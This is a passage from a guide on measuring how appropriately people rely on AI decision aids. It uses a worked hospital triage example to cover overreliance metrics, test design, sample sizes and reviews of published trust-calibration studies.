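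The aid is 30 percentage points less reliable with children than with adults, but the nurses accept its advice equally often for both. With adults, they do 15 points worse than if they had always followed the aid. With children, they do 2.5 points worse than an average nurse does alone. Neither problem is visible in the combined accuracy of 70%.

Equal agreement is worse than it looks, because the aid influenced nurses more for children, where they had less reason to rely on it. Average nurses who ignored the aid would still agree with it about 64 times for adults but only 53.5 times for children. If they agreed 75 times for both, the advice added about 11 agreements for adults and more than 21 for children.

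Discrimination can also be misleading when testers combine the groups. For example, a nurse might accept all the advice about adults and reject all the advice about children. If she accepts 90 of 150 pieces of right advice and 10 of 50 pieces of wrong advice, her overall d′ is about 1.1. But she cannot tell right advice from wrong within either group, and only 65% of her decisions are right. She has noticed that the aid is worse with children, but not that its advice about them is still right more than half the time.

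Splitting the results leaves fewer cases in each part. Only ten pieces of wrong advice concern adults. If nurses accept five of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the overreliance rate runs from 24% to 76%. The hospital needs far more cases of wrong advice about adults to get a useful estimate of that rate.

### Relying too much or relying in the wrong cases

The rates so far are based on how each decision turned out. When an average nurse sensibly follows the aid's advice for an adult and it proves wrong, her decision still counts towards the overreliance rate.

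Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare users with an imaginary ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the user's first decision and the aid's advice. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely the decision and the advice are to be right, and picks the better one. A user's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they take the aid's advice. They over-rely if that share is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-rely if it is lower.

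The method then asks how much accuracy users lose, and why. It needs four figures, which are easy to find for version 1:

- The baseline is the accuracy of always following whichever is better overall, the nurse or the aid. Here it is the aid's 75%.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's accuracy. If she could always pick the right side in a disagreement, she would be wrong only about the 15 patients for whom nurse and aid are both wrong, so the benchmark is 185 of 200, or 92.5%.
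- The nurses take the advice in 35 of 85 disagreements. Someone who took it equally often, but only when it was right, would get 170 of 200 decisions right, or 85%.
- The nurses' actual accuracy is 70%.

The gap between 92.5% and 85% is the reliance loss, which comes from taking advice too often or too rarely. The gap between 85% and 70% is the discrimination loss, which comes from taking it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, 17.5 points here, to compare different experiments. Plain percentage points are easier to read when comparing versions of one aid.

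| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which nurses take the advice | 35 of 85 | 58 of 85 | 26 of 85 |
| Best possible accuracy at that reliance level | 85% | 88.5% | 80.5% |
| Actual accuracy | 70% | 73.5% | 80.5% |
| Reliance loss | 7.5 points | 4 points | 12 points |
| Discrimination loss | 15 points | 15 points | 0 points |

The discrimination loss is the same for versions 1 and 2, so all of version 2's gain comes from a better overall level of reliance. Nurses using version 3 take advice only when it is right, but they could safely take it nearly twice as often. The hospital should therefore work on different problems in each version.

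Version 1 also shows a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in earlier research. Its overreliance rate of 60% suggests that nurses trust the aid too much, but they under-rely on it compared with the ideal decision-maker. They take its advice in only 35 of the 85 disagreements, and the ideal decision-maker would take it in 50. A hospital that responded to the 60% by telling nurses to be more careful could make their decisions worse.

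The benchmark of 92.5% is an upper limit, because it assumes someone could have worked out the right answer in every disagreement. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. If age were the only useful clue, the best rule would be to follow the aid for adults only, which gives 78.75%. Measured against that limit, version 1's total loss is 8.75 points instead of 22.5. Version 3's nurses score above 78.75%, so they must be using other clues, such as the findings on the screen. The true benchmark lies between the two limits, and testers should report both.

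The framework changed how three published experiments are interpreted. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people took the AI's advice more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from taking the advice on the wrong questions, so general warnings about the AI's accuracy would not have helped much.

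Another experiment, which used hotel reviews, could not have shown much about how well people and AI complement each other. Its AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of their own judgement would have added little.

In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, and others saw it only after making their own. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the new analysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the AI.

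The method requires the user's own judgement of each case, and it applies only when the user chooses between that judgement and the aid's. The discrimination loss doesn't show whether users misjudged the aid or themselves.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 experiments by what the researchers meant by appropriate reliance. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only initial disagreements. The other two took the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which asks whether the technology's influence on the user did good or harm. The labels differ most in these cases:

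| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |

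"Beneficial overreliance" is a confusing name for a nurse correcting her mistake after seeing good advice. The dominance view is right that harm matters, but most readers would assume that anything called overreliance should be reduced.

Researchers also divide by different totals when they calculate overreliance. In the triage example, nurses using version 1 accept 30 of 50 pieces of wrong advice, an overreliance rate of 60%. If testers count only the 35 of those cases in which the nurse's initial answer was right, nurses switch to the wrong advice in 15, or 43%. The formula in the review's appendix divides those 15 by all 85 cases in which the nurse initially disagreed with the advice, which gives 18%. All three rates describe the same decisions, so readers can't interpret an overreliance rate unless researchers state which total they used.

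According to Raees and Papangelis, thirteen of the experiments measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance. Measuring only one of these errors has the same weakness as limiting only one. Sixteen experiments reported final accuracy. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure shows whether the advice was right.

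Most of these measures are also designed for advice that people either accept or reject. They work poorly when a language model drafts a discharge plan and the nurse keeps half of it. Testers could break the plan into separate recommendations and score each one, but they would then have to decide how much each one matters.

Advice in the form of a number is easier to handle. Researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards it:

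weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a nurse first puts a patient's risk at 20% and settles on 40% after the aid gives 60%, she has moved halfway to the advice, so its weight is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts using an AI had an average weight of 0.51. The weight can't be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, and the average doesn't show whether people were right to move toward the advice. Testers can find that out by calculating one average for advice that was closer to the truth than the first estimate and another for advice that was further away.

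### A learning algorithm as a yardstick

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) measures calibration by "trust calibration distance", the total reward the team could have earned minus the reward it did earn. With one point for each right decision, the distance is just the number of wrong decisions: 60 for version 1, 53 for version 2 and 39 for version 3. It becomes more useful when some mistakes are worse than others, for example if missing a heart attack loses ten points and an unnecessary admission loses one. But it also includes the 15 cases in which nurse and aid were both wrong, so it is an odd measure of trust.

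Their other proposal is an indicator that shows when to trust each opinion. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options based on the facts of each case and learns from the reward that follows. For each patient, the algorithm would take in the facts of the case, the nurse's opinion, the aid's advice and the decision the nurse was about to make. It would estimate the best answer and mark any opinion that matched it as one to trust. Once the outcome was known, it would update its estimates.

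Henrique and Santos tried three such algorithms on data from earlier experiments. In one experiment, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from 504 videos. When the paper's point scores are converted to percentages, the endoscopists were right in about 80% of cases alone and 85% with an AI that was right in 87%. The best algorithm reached 96%, but the worst reached 75%, less than the endoscopists alone. On one set of speed-dating predictions, the best reached 94% and the worst 40%, while people with AI advice got 64%. No algorithm was best on all the data, so a hospital would have to pick one using earlier cases and might choose a poor one.

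The 96% measures how good the algorithm's answers are, not how well endoscopists would use them, because nobody has tried the indicator with people making live decisions. Nurses who saw the indicator would in effect have a second decision aid and would need to work out when to trust it. The indicator also needs quick and accurate feedback, but the triage hospital learns the right answers only after 30 days.

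A hospital could still use such an algorithm to analyse a finished test. If the algorithm learns to predict the aid's errors from the visible facts, designers could show the pattern on the screen or trainers could teach it. If a suitable algorithm with plenty of data finds no pattern, the hospital has less reason to expect nurses to find one.

### Which measures to use

No test needs all of these measures. The smallest useful set depends on what the hospital wants to decide.

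| Purpose | Minimum measures | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether an aid meets a requirement | Overreliance and underreliance rates with intervals, and the number of wrong decisions, all split by operating condition | One step |
| Compare two screens or training courses | The same, plus RAIR and RSR, or d′ and c where user and aid first disagree | Two steps, or one step with a control group |
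| Decide whether a person should review the advice at all | Accuracy of users alone, the aid alone and both together, split by operating condition | One step with a control group |
| Find out why decisions are poor | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Two steps |
| Monitor an aid in daily use | Agreement rate for each operating condition, plus overreliance and underreliance in a sample of cases with known answers | Normal work |

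Agreement is on the list for daily use because the hospital can calculate it without waiting for the right answers. A sudden change is a reason to look at some cases, but the hospital can't tell from it whether nurses have become better or worse at using the aid.

Human review should make decisions more accurate than those of either the users alone or the aid alone. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance this way. Only version 3 meets this standard, with 80.5% accuracy against 67.5% for the nurses alone and 75% for the aid alone. A hospital may still keep human review for other reasons when a version falls short, but it should then know how many right decisions it loses by doing so.

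The set of measures for checking requirements includes the number of wrong decisions because of cases like version 3. Nurses using version 3 have an underreliance rate of 16%, above the hospital's limit of 15%, but they make 39 wrong decisions in 200, fewer than the 42.5 that nurses would make if they exactly met both of the hospital's limits.

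## Running a trust test with representative users

A trust test gives representative users cases whose right answers the testers already know, then records what the users decide and what they think of the aid. Before any users arrive, the hospital runs the triage aid alone on patients the developer has never seen and finds that its advice is right for 90% of adults and 60% of children. The developer must then leave the software unchanged until the test is over, because an update could alter those figures.

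Running the aid alone also gives testers a stock of its real mistakes. With 500 adults and 500 children, they would find about 50 cases of wrong advice for adults and 200 for children. They can then draw on this stock to give each nurse 20 adult cases, two with wrong advice, and 20 child cases, eight with wrong advice, so that the error rates match those at work.

Different nurses should see different patients. If they all saw the same ten AI mistakes, one absurd mistake would account for a tenth of the result, no matter how many nurses took part. The analysis in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* handles a similar problem with statistical models that allow for similarities between readings of the same patient and between readings by the same radiologist.

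### When the aid's mistakes are rare

If 16 nurses each review 40 cases with an aid that is right 98% of the time, they will see about 13 mistakes between them, too few for a useful estimate of the overreliance rate. Testers can raise the share of wrong advice to 25%, but the nurses would then be using a much worse aid than the real one, and they might notice.

People become more reluctant to use a tool after seeing it make more errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the AI succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant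 difference to the bids.

Changing how common a disease is among the test cases can also affect users. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI read a set of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. They caught a markedly larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised markedly more false alarms. Part of the difference may be because they could not see the patients' earlier images.

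*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites research in which high accuracy made people more likely to follow automation when it was wrong. A test with 25% wrong advice may therefore understate how often nurses would accept the rare mistakes of an aid that is right 98% of the time. If nurses exceed the 40% limit even when mistakes are common, the hospital can take the failure seriously, but a pass is weaker evidence.

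Testers can reduce the problem by making the aid's first suggestions correct, so that participants have some reason to trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong, so the radiologists may still have grown suspicious as they went on.

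Testers can also count only the first piece of wrong advice each nurse sees, before any mistake has made her suspicious, but this requires many more nurses. Another option is to raise the error rate equally for two versions of an aid and compare them. This shows which version is better, but not whether either meets a fixed limit. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* recommends reading its own behavioural results as relative effects for this reason. Giving rare cases less weight in the analysis does not solve the problem, because it corrects the mix of cases but not the change in the nurses' behaviour.

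### Training as the staff will receive it

The test nurses' training should match the rest of the staff's down to the wording, because small differences in phrasing can affect people's judgments. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images of dark and light cells with an AI's help. In the first phase, those who were told the AI was "20% wrong" misjudged 13% of the images on which it tended to mislead people. Those who were told, equivalently, that it was "80% correct" misjudged 20% of these images, and those given no information misjudged 29%.

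The practice cases have to match too. *Check the box!* cites earlier research in which people who encountered system errors during training later checked the system more carefully.

A morning's training also can't reproduce the habits nurses develop over months. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a guide to testing military AI, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) recommend giving units a long period with a system before the formal test, because complacency usually takes time to develop. The hospital could let half of its test nurses use the aid for six weeks before the test and test the other half straight after training.

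### Leaving users free to decline the aid

According to Porter and colleagues, military tests normally require people, openly or implicitly, to use the system under test. This ensures that testers see the system in every condition they planned, but it keeps them from learning whether people would have chosen to use it there. As a result, they can't tell whether reliance is too high or too low.

Suppose nurses are right in 78.75% of cases when they use the triage aid and 67.5% when they don't, and a third of them would switch it off on an ordinary shift. If a test required everyone to use the aid, the measured accuracy would be 78.75%, but accuracy on the ward would be 75%.

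Nurses may not use the aid even if the hospital orders them to. Porter and colleagues doubt that orders are enough in the military, where people leave equipment behind, turn it off or ignore it despite official instructions. The crews that Brewer and colleagues observed at Fort Carson did many tasks by hand although they had automation for them, which testers learned only because the crews had a choice.

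Nurses who are free to choose when to use the aid may decline it in the cases that testers most want to see. Porter and colleagues recommend combining structured tests with freer observation. For the triage aid, testers could show the advice on the screen from the start for each of the 40 planned patients and have nurses accept or reject it. The nurses would spend another hour working through a simulated waiting room, opening the advice only if they wanted it. Testers would record how often nurses opened it for adults and for children.

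The free hour may also reveal habits nobody planned for. A nurse might enter a child's case twice with slightly different symptoms to see whether the advice changes, or read the advice only after telling the parents her decision. In its summary of CDAO's framework, the Department of Defense's February guidebook tells testers to set aside resources for such "free-play" testing and to follow up any unexpected behaviour.

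Nurses in a simulation also know that their mistakes won't harm a patient. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* tested radiologists with planted AI errors. The paper lists as its most important limitation that they faced no legal, financial or psychological consequences for a mistake. Anthis and colleagues dealt with the lack of consequences by making participants risk real money to use the AI. A hospital could pay a small bonus for good decisions, with a larger deduction for sending a sick patient home than for an unnecessary admission.

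### Busy shifts, quiet shifts and experience

People perform badly when they have far too much or far too little to do. When overloaded, they drop some tasks, and checking the aid's advice is an easy one to drop. When they have too little to do, they get bored and stop paying attention. Porter and colleagues write that military tests often include only fairly undemanding scenarios, which would miss the effects of overload. A short test of any kind is also likely to miss the effects of boredom.

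Testers could therefore give each nurse 20 of her 40 patients at a normal pace and 20 in a rush, with five pieces of wrong advice in each half. Half the nurses should start with the rush, so that tiredness doesn't distort the comparison. Another group should face the same rush without the aid. If they do as well, the aid hasn't helped with the workload and may only have replaced one task with the task of managing the aid. Quiet night shifts are harder to simulate, so the hospital may have to study them on the ward.

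The mix of experience among test users also affects the result, but findings differ on how well experience protects against automation bias. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 cases. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable with or without AI.

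In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. They did better than inexperienced radiologists, who fell from 80% to 20%, but the wrong suggestions still misled them often. A hospital shouldn't assume that its senior nurses will catch the aid's mistakes. It should report their results separately, and also separate nurses who are new to the job from those who are new only to the aid.

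### Linking decisions, ratings and interviews

For the 40 decisions that count towards the requirement, the nurses see the advice from the start, as they would at work. Testers can then add a smaller set of patients for whom each nurse records a decision, sees the advice and decides again. This set comes last so that the habit of deciding before seeing the advice doesn't affect the main result.

Comparing users' first and final decisions can reveal problems that overall accuracy hides. In one part of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their first decision. They were better at resisting bad advice than at taking good advice. They kept 84% of their correct first decisions when the AI was wrong, but also kept 41% of their wrong first decisions when it was right.

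Testers should keep one record of every decision, listing the nurse's number, the patient's age group, the advice, the right answer, the time taken, how busy the nurse was and her latest trust rating. Interviewers can use it to choose cases to replay. Testers can also use it to compare what each nurse believes with what she did, as with these four invented nurses, whose aid is right for 60% of children.

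| Nurse | Her estimate of the aid's reliability with children | Wrong advice about children accepted | What she says about a replayed case | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60% | 7 of 8 | "To override it I have to phone the doctor" | She doubts the advice, but rejecting it is too much work |
| F | 90% | 7 of 8 | "It's nearly always right" | She trusts it too much |
| G | 60% | 2 of 8 | "I check toddlers myself" | Her trust and her reliance both fit the aid |
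| H | 90% | 2 of 8 | "I'd decided before I looked" | She thinks well of the aid but hardly uses it |

Testers who kept only group averages would report that nurses estimate 75% and accept 56% of the wrong advice about children. They might recommend a lecture on the aid's weaknesses, which nurse E doesn't need.

### Debriefing and testing again

After the interviews, testers should tell the nurses which advice was wrong and whether the test contained more mistakes than the aid normally makes. Otherwise, a nurse who has just seen ten mistakes from an aid that rarely makes any could go back to the ward distrusting good advice. If testers misled anyone about where the advice came from, they should say so then too. Anthis and colleagues waited until the end of the study to debrief participants and give them the results of their own attempts with the AI, so that nobody learned from those results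 partway through.

The debriefing has to come after the interview, or nurses will explain their decisions with knowledge they didn't have at the time. Testers should also ask them not to discuss the cases with colleagues who haven't taken part yet. Testers should plant mistakes only in simulations, not in real patient care.

The hospital should repeat the test with new patients after several weeks of normal use. If overreliance rises while the aid's reliability stays the same, that would suggest complacency. But nurses who remember the first test may be looking for mistakes, so the second test should include some nurses who have used the aid for just as long and never been tested.

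### How many users the test needs

Suppose the hospital expects an overreliance rate near 30% and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. If every decision were independent, the number of decisions on wrong advice would be:

decisions = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin² = 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81

Decisions by the same nurse tend to be alike, so the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect. With ten pieces of wrong advice per nurse and a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same nurse, it is:

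design effect = 1 + (decisions per nurse − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

The hospital therefore needs about 81 × 1.9 = 154 decisions on wrong advice, or 16 nurses.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess until a pilot test provides a better figure. It means that the nurses' individual overreliance rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the correlation would be 0.19, the design effect would be 2.7, and the test would need 22 nurses.

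Recruiting more nurses helps more than giving each nurse more cases. If 16 nurses each judged 20 pieces of wrong advice, their 320 decisions would be as informative as 110 independent ones. If 32 nurses each judged ten, their 320 decisions would be as informative as 168 independent ones.

Sixteen nurses are also too few to estimate the rate for adults separately. Each nurse sees only two pieces of wrong advice about adults, which makes 32 in all. If the rate for adults is also near 30%, estimating it to within 10 points would take about 45 nurses.

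### Judging the result against the limit

Under the requirement, the upper end of the 95% interval must not exceed 40%. To calculate the interval, testers first divide the number of decisions by the design effect.

| Wrong advice accepted | Equivalent independent decisions | 95% Wilson interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50, each by a different nurse | 50 | 19% to 44% | Fail |
| 15 of 50, by five nurses | 26 | 16% to 49% | Fail |
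| 48 of 160, by 16 nurses | 84 | 21% to 40.5% | Fail |
| 47 of 160, by 16 nurses | 84 | 21% to 39.8% | Pass |
| 54 of 180, by 18 nurses | 95 | 22% to 39.9% | Pass |

A result of 30% from 50 decisions doesn't pass, because the true rate could easily be above 40%. With 16 nurses, 30% still narrowly fails, although the hospital planned for a margin of 10 points. This is because the planning formula gives a symmetrical margin, while the Wilson interval extends slightly further above 30% than below it. A result of 30% would pass with 18 nurses.

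If an aid's true overreliance rate is 30%, testing it with 18 nurses is still risky for the developer. About half of such tests would show a rate above 30% by chance, and the aid would fail. The hospital needs about 35 nurses to give the aid an 80% chance of passing. If the true rate is 20%, 16 nurses will almost always be enough.

It can be harder to show that nurses stay within the 15% limit on rejecting right advice. Each nurse sees 30 pieces of right advice, so at the same correlation the design effect is 3.9, and 480 decisions by 16 nurses are equivalent to only 123 independent decisions. To pass, the nurses could reject at most 41 of the 480, or 8.5%. If the hospital expects nurses to reject 10%, it needs to test at least 26 nurses.

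The hospital has to set the number of nurses and the exclusion rules before it sees results. If testers kept adding nurses and stopped as soon as the interval fell below 40%, a bad aid would have many chances to pass by luck.

### Facewise and READIT

In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues built two decision aids for an experiment and tested them with people who do the relevant work. Facewise compares the photo on an identity document with a photo taken at an airport checkpoint and advises whether they show the same person. READIT groups and summarises news reports for intelligence analysts.

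Salehi and colleagues wanted to validate the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), a checklist based on US standards for intelligence reports. Users rate a system from 1 to 4 on nine criteria, such as how well it identifies its sources, shows uncertainty and explains its logic. The researchers made two versions of each aid, one designed to score high on the checklist and one designed to score low. The high version of Facewise, for example, showed the AI's confidence level and gave details about its training data.

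| | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | READIT, high | READIT, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 73 officers | 73 officers | 11 analysts | 12 analysts |
| MAST score (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust on the 12-item scale (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Task result | 77% right | 75% right | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

Airport security officers trusted the high version of Facewise significantly more on the 12-item scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury, but not on a second trust questionnaire. They also took longer per decision, 13.3 seconds instead of 11.3. Their accuracy was not significantly better, with a 95% interval for the difference of roughly zero to 4 points in favour of the high version. The READIT groups were too small to show much about trust or the quality of the analysts' reports on a fictional terrorist plot.

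MAST scores correlated with ratings of trust, credibility and benefit, which suggests that the checklist mostly measures users' general opinion of a system. Participants also read a description of the relevant features beside each MAST question, so the high versions had an advantage even if users hadn't noticed those features themselves. A hospital that chose an aid by its MAST score would probably get one that its staff liked, but not necessarily one that improved their decisions.

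Facewise would have been a good test of calibration. Half of its 80 pairs of photos were easy and half were difficult, and the AI was right in more than 95% of the easy pairs but only about 60% of the difficult ones. Officers gave a first judgement before they saw the AI's advice, and each would have seen about 16 mistakes among the difficult pairs alone. That is enough to compare how often officers accepted right and wrong advice in each group, but Salehi and colleagues analysed overall accuracy and say they did not examine whether trust was calibrated. The AI alone was right in roughly 78% of pairs, so there is no sign that the officers improved on it.

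They also removed six officers for very slow responses and low accuracy. Excluding them may be reasonable in a checklist study, but in a reliance test it could remove the people who accept the most wrong advice.

### The US Army's tests of armed robots

The US Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory has tried to measure soldiers' trust in much more realistic conditions. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers in all, as part of a Pentagon programme on calibrated trust.

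| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with small and larger numbers of them |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched live fire |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used new systems against an opposing force, by day and night |
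| Engineering exercise | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning tools in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones or practised with the armed robot |

In the force-on-force exercise, 11 soldiers with an armed drone filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. This timing lets testers separate the effect of training from the effect of experience. If trust rose during training and fell during the missions, the training probably gave soldiers too high an opinion of the drone. Researchers also lived alongside the soldiers for a month and recorded them with body cameras and microphones as they planned, fought and reviewed their missions.

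The live-fire event included a direct test of whether trust follows reliability. The laboratory assigned 18 soldiers to three groups, with a different level of drone success in each. Calibrated trust should have differed between the groups in the same order. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users completed a round of practice.

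Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report whether trust differed between the groups, and in 2025 they were still analysing the data. They concluded that their new questionnaire, which asked soldiers to compare AI with a human "battle buddy", might not be a clear measure of trust. The answers formed four factors, one of which made little sense. Some questions were also confusing or asked about two things at once.

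A presentation by the laboratory's Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, describes a more direct question. Soldiers were asked what percentage confidence an AI would need before they acted on its report that a target was a person, a robot or a vehicle. Testers could compare the answers with how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. Only 22 soldiers answered the main version, and ten answered a pilot version.

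The Army's work is therefore more useful as a method than as evidence about trust. A hospital could copy the timing of the questionnaires and the groups with different success rates. It could also build mistakes from its early events into a virtual environment, as the laboratory did, so that later participants face problems that really occurred.

### What to check after a failed test

If a result falls outside its limit, the hospital can't tell from that alone whether to change the aid, the training, the staffing or the test. The other records narrow the possibilities, and a small follow-up can usually check the most likely one before anyone pays for a remedy.

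| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses accept too much wrong advice and overestimate the aid | Training or screens oversell it | Compare their estimates before and after training |
| Nurses accept too much wrong advice but estimate the aid's reliability correctly | Rejecting advice takes too much time or effort | Time the rejections, then repeat some cases with an easier way to reject |
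| Overreliance is high only during the rush | Nurses have no time to check | Repeat the rush with fewer patients per nurse |
| Agreement is as high for children as for adults | Nurses haven't noticed the difference in reliability, or can't act on it | Ask an open question about where the aid is weak, then show half of the nurses its reliability by age |
| Nurses reject more and more right advice as the session goes on | Early mistakes destroyed their trust, or the test contained too many | Plot acceptance against case order and test a new group at the normal error rate |
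| Nurses seldom open the advice when they have a choice | It arrives too late, or they do well without it | Record when they decide and how accurate they are alone |
| A few nurses accept almost all wrong advice | They lack skill or confidence, or have stopped checking | Compare their first decisions with those of other nurses |
| The observed rate is below 40% but the interval is not | The sample is too small | Plan a larger test with new nurses and patients |
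| Nurses pass at first but fail six weeks later | They have become complacent, or the aid has changed | Rerun the aid alone, then test newly trained nurses on the same patients |
| Trust ratings rise but decisions don't improve | Users are responding to the presentation | Change the aid's real reliability and see whether the ratings follow |

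## How closely trust follows reliability in experiments

Researchers have often varied how reliable a decision aid is, or appears to be, to see whether users' trust changes with it. On average, trust usually rises and falls with reliability, as long as users can see how well the aid performs. Users are much worse at telling which individual pieces of advice are wrong, whether they are doctors or online volunteers.

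Trust that matches an aid's reliability on average does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose nurses accept the triage aid's advice for 90% of adults and 60% of children, exactly matching its reliability for each group, but choose at random which advice to reject. They would be right for 82% of adults and 52% of children, or 67% overall. They would do slightly better without the aid (67.5%) and much better by accepting all its advice (75%).

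### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked online workers in the United States to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could then change their own.

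In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, some heard nothing about the model's accuracy. Others heard that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same predictions. People who heard 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched.

Halfway through, participants learned how well they had done and that the model had been right in 80% of the first 20 cases. After that, the model's stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation. In a second experiment, with 757 people, stated accuracy still had an effect after people had seen the model get everything right, but no detectable effect after they had seen it get only 55% right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's record in the first half and then showed everyone the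 same predictions in the second. Reliance in the second half depended on the record people had seen, both among those told the model was 50% accurate and among those told it was 90% accurate.

Average trust responds to both kinds of evidence, but people may give them the wrong weights. A record of 16 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from 58% to 92%, while the stated figures came from 500 cases. If the new cases were like the old ones, someone who had been told 90% should still have expected about 90% after seeing the 20 results, and someone who had been told 60% about 61%. Participants, who knew only that the earlier data set was large, let the 20 cases override most of what they had been told.

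That would be a mistake with a stable aid, but it could be sensible in a hospital whose patients differ from the ones the developer tested, because the developer's figure may be a poor guide to local performance there. Users can't tell from the figure alone which situation they are in.

Yin and colleagues also looked at why trust changed after the feedback. Their data suggest that people compared the model's record with their own and trusted it more if it had done better, unless it fell far short of its stated accuracy. This is the right comparison, but it is unreliable when the records are short. The triage aid is right for 60% of children and an average nurse for 67.5%. If she compares their results on 20 children, the aid will have more correct answers than she does about a quarter of the time.

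Stating a model's accuracy can also raise trust even when the figure is low. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to spot deceptive text trusted a model more when told it was 50% accurate than when given no figure. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. Yin and colleagues found no clear difference between stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% and stating none, so the effect may depend on the task or the wording.

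People detect very large differences in accuracy more easily. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 3%, 76% and 97% of the time. The more accurate the classifier, the more willing people were to move towards its answer, whatever explanations came with it. However, the gap between 3% and 76% is much larger than the differences most hospitals need nurses to detect.

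Trust may not follow gradual changes in accuracy, even when people notice them. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 people saw an image-detection system's accuracy rise, fall or stay the same over several rounds, with no significant effect on their trust ratings. People who had to correct the system trusted it less than those who only watched, even if it was improving. Among those who corrected it, people who saw it improve agreed more strongly that it was updating correctly than people who saw constant accuracy. A hospital that asks nurses to report the aid's mistakes could therefore lower their trust in it without making that trust more accurate.

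All these figures describe a model's overall performance, but a model can also output a confidence level for each prediction. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence together. Stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow the model more than its confidence did. That is a problem for users who need to identify which advice is wrong, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every case.

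### Agreement with the user's own judgement

Users often have no accuracy figure for a model and learn the right answers much later, if at all. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people in this situation judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

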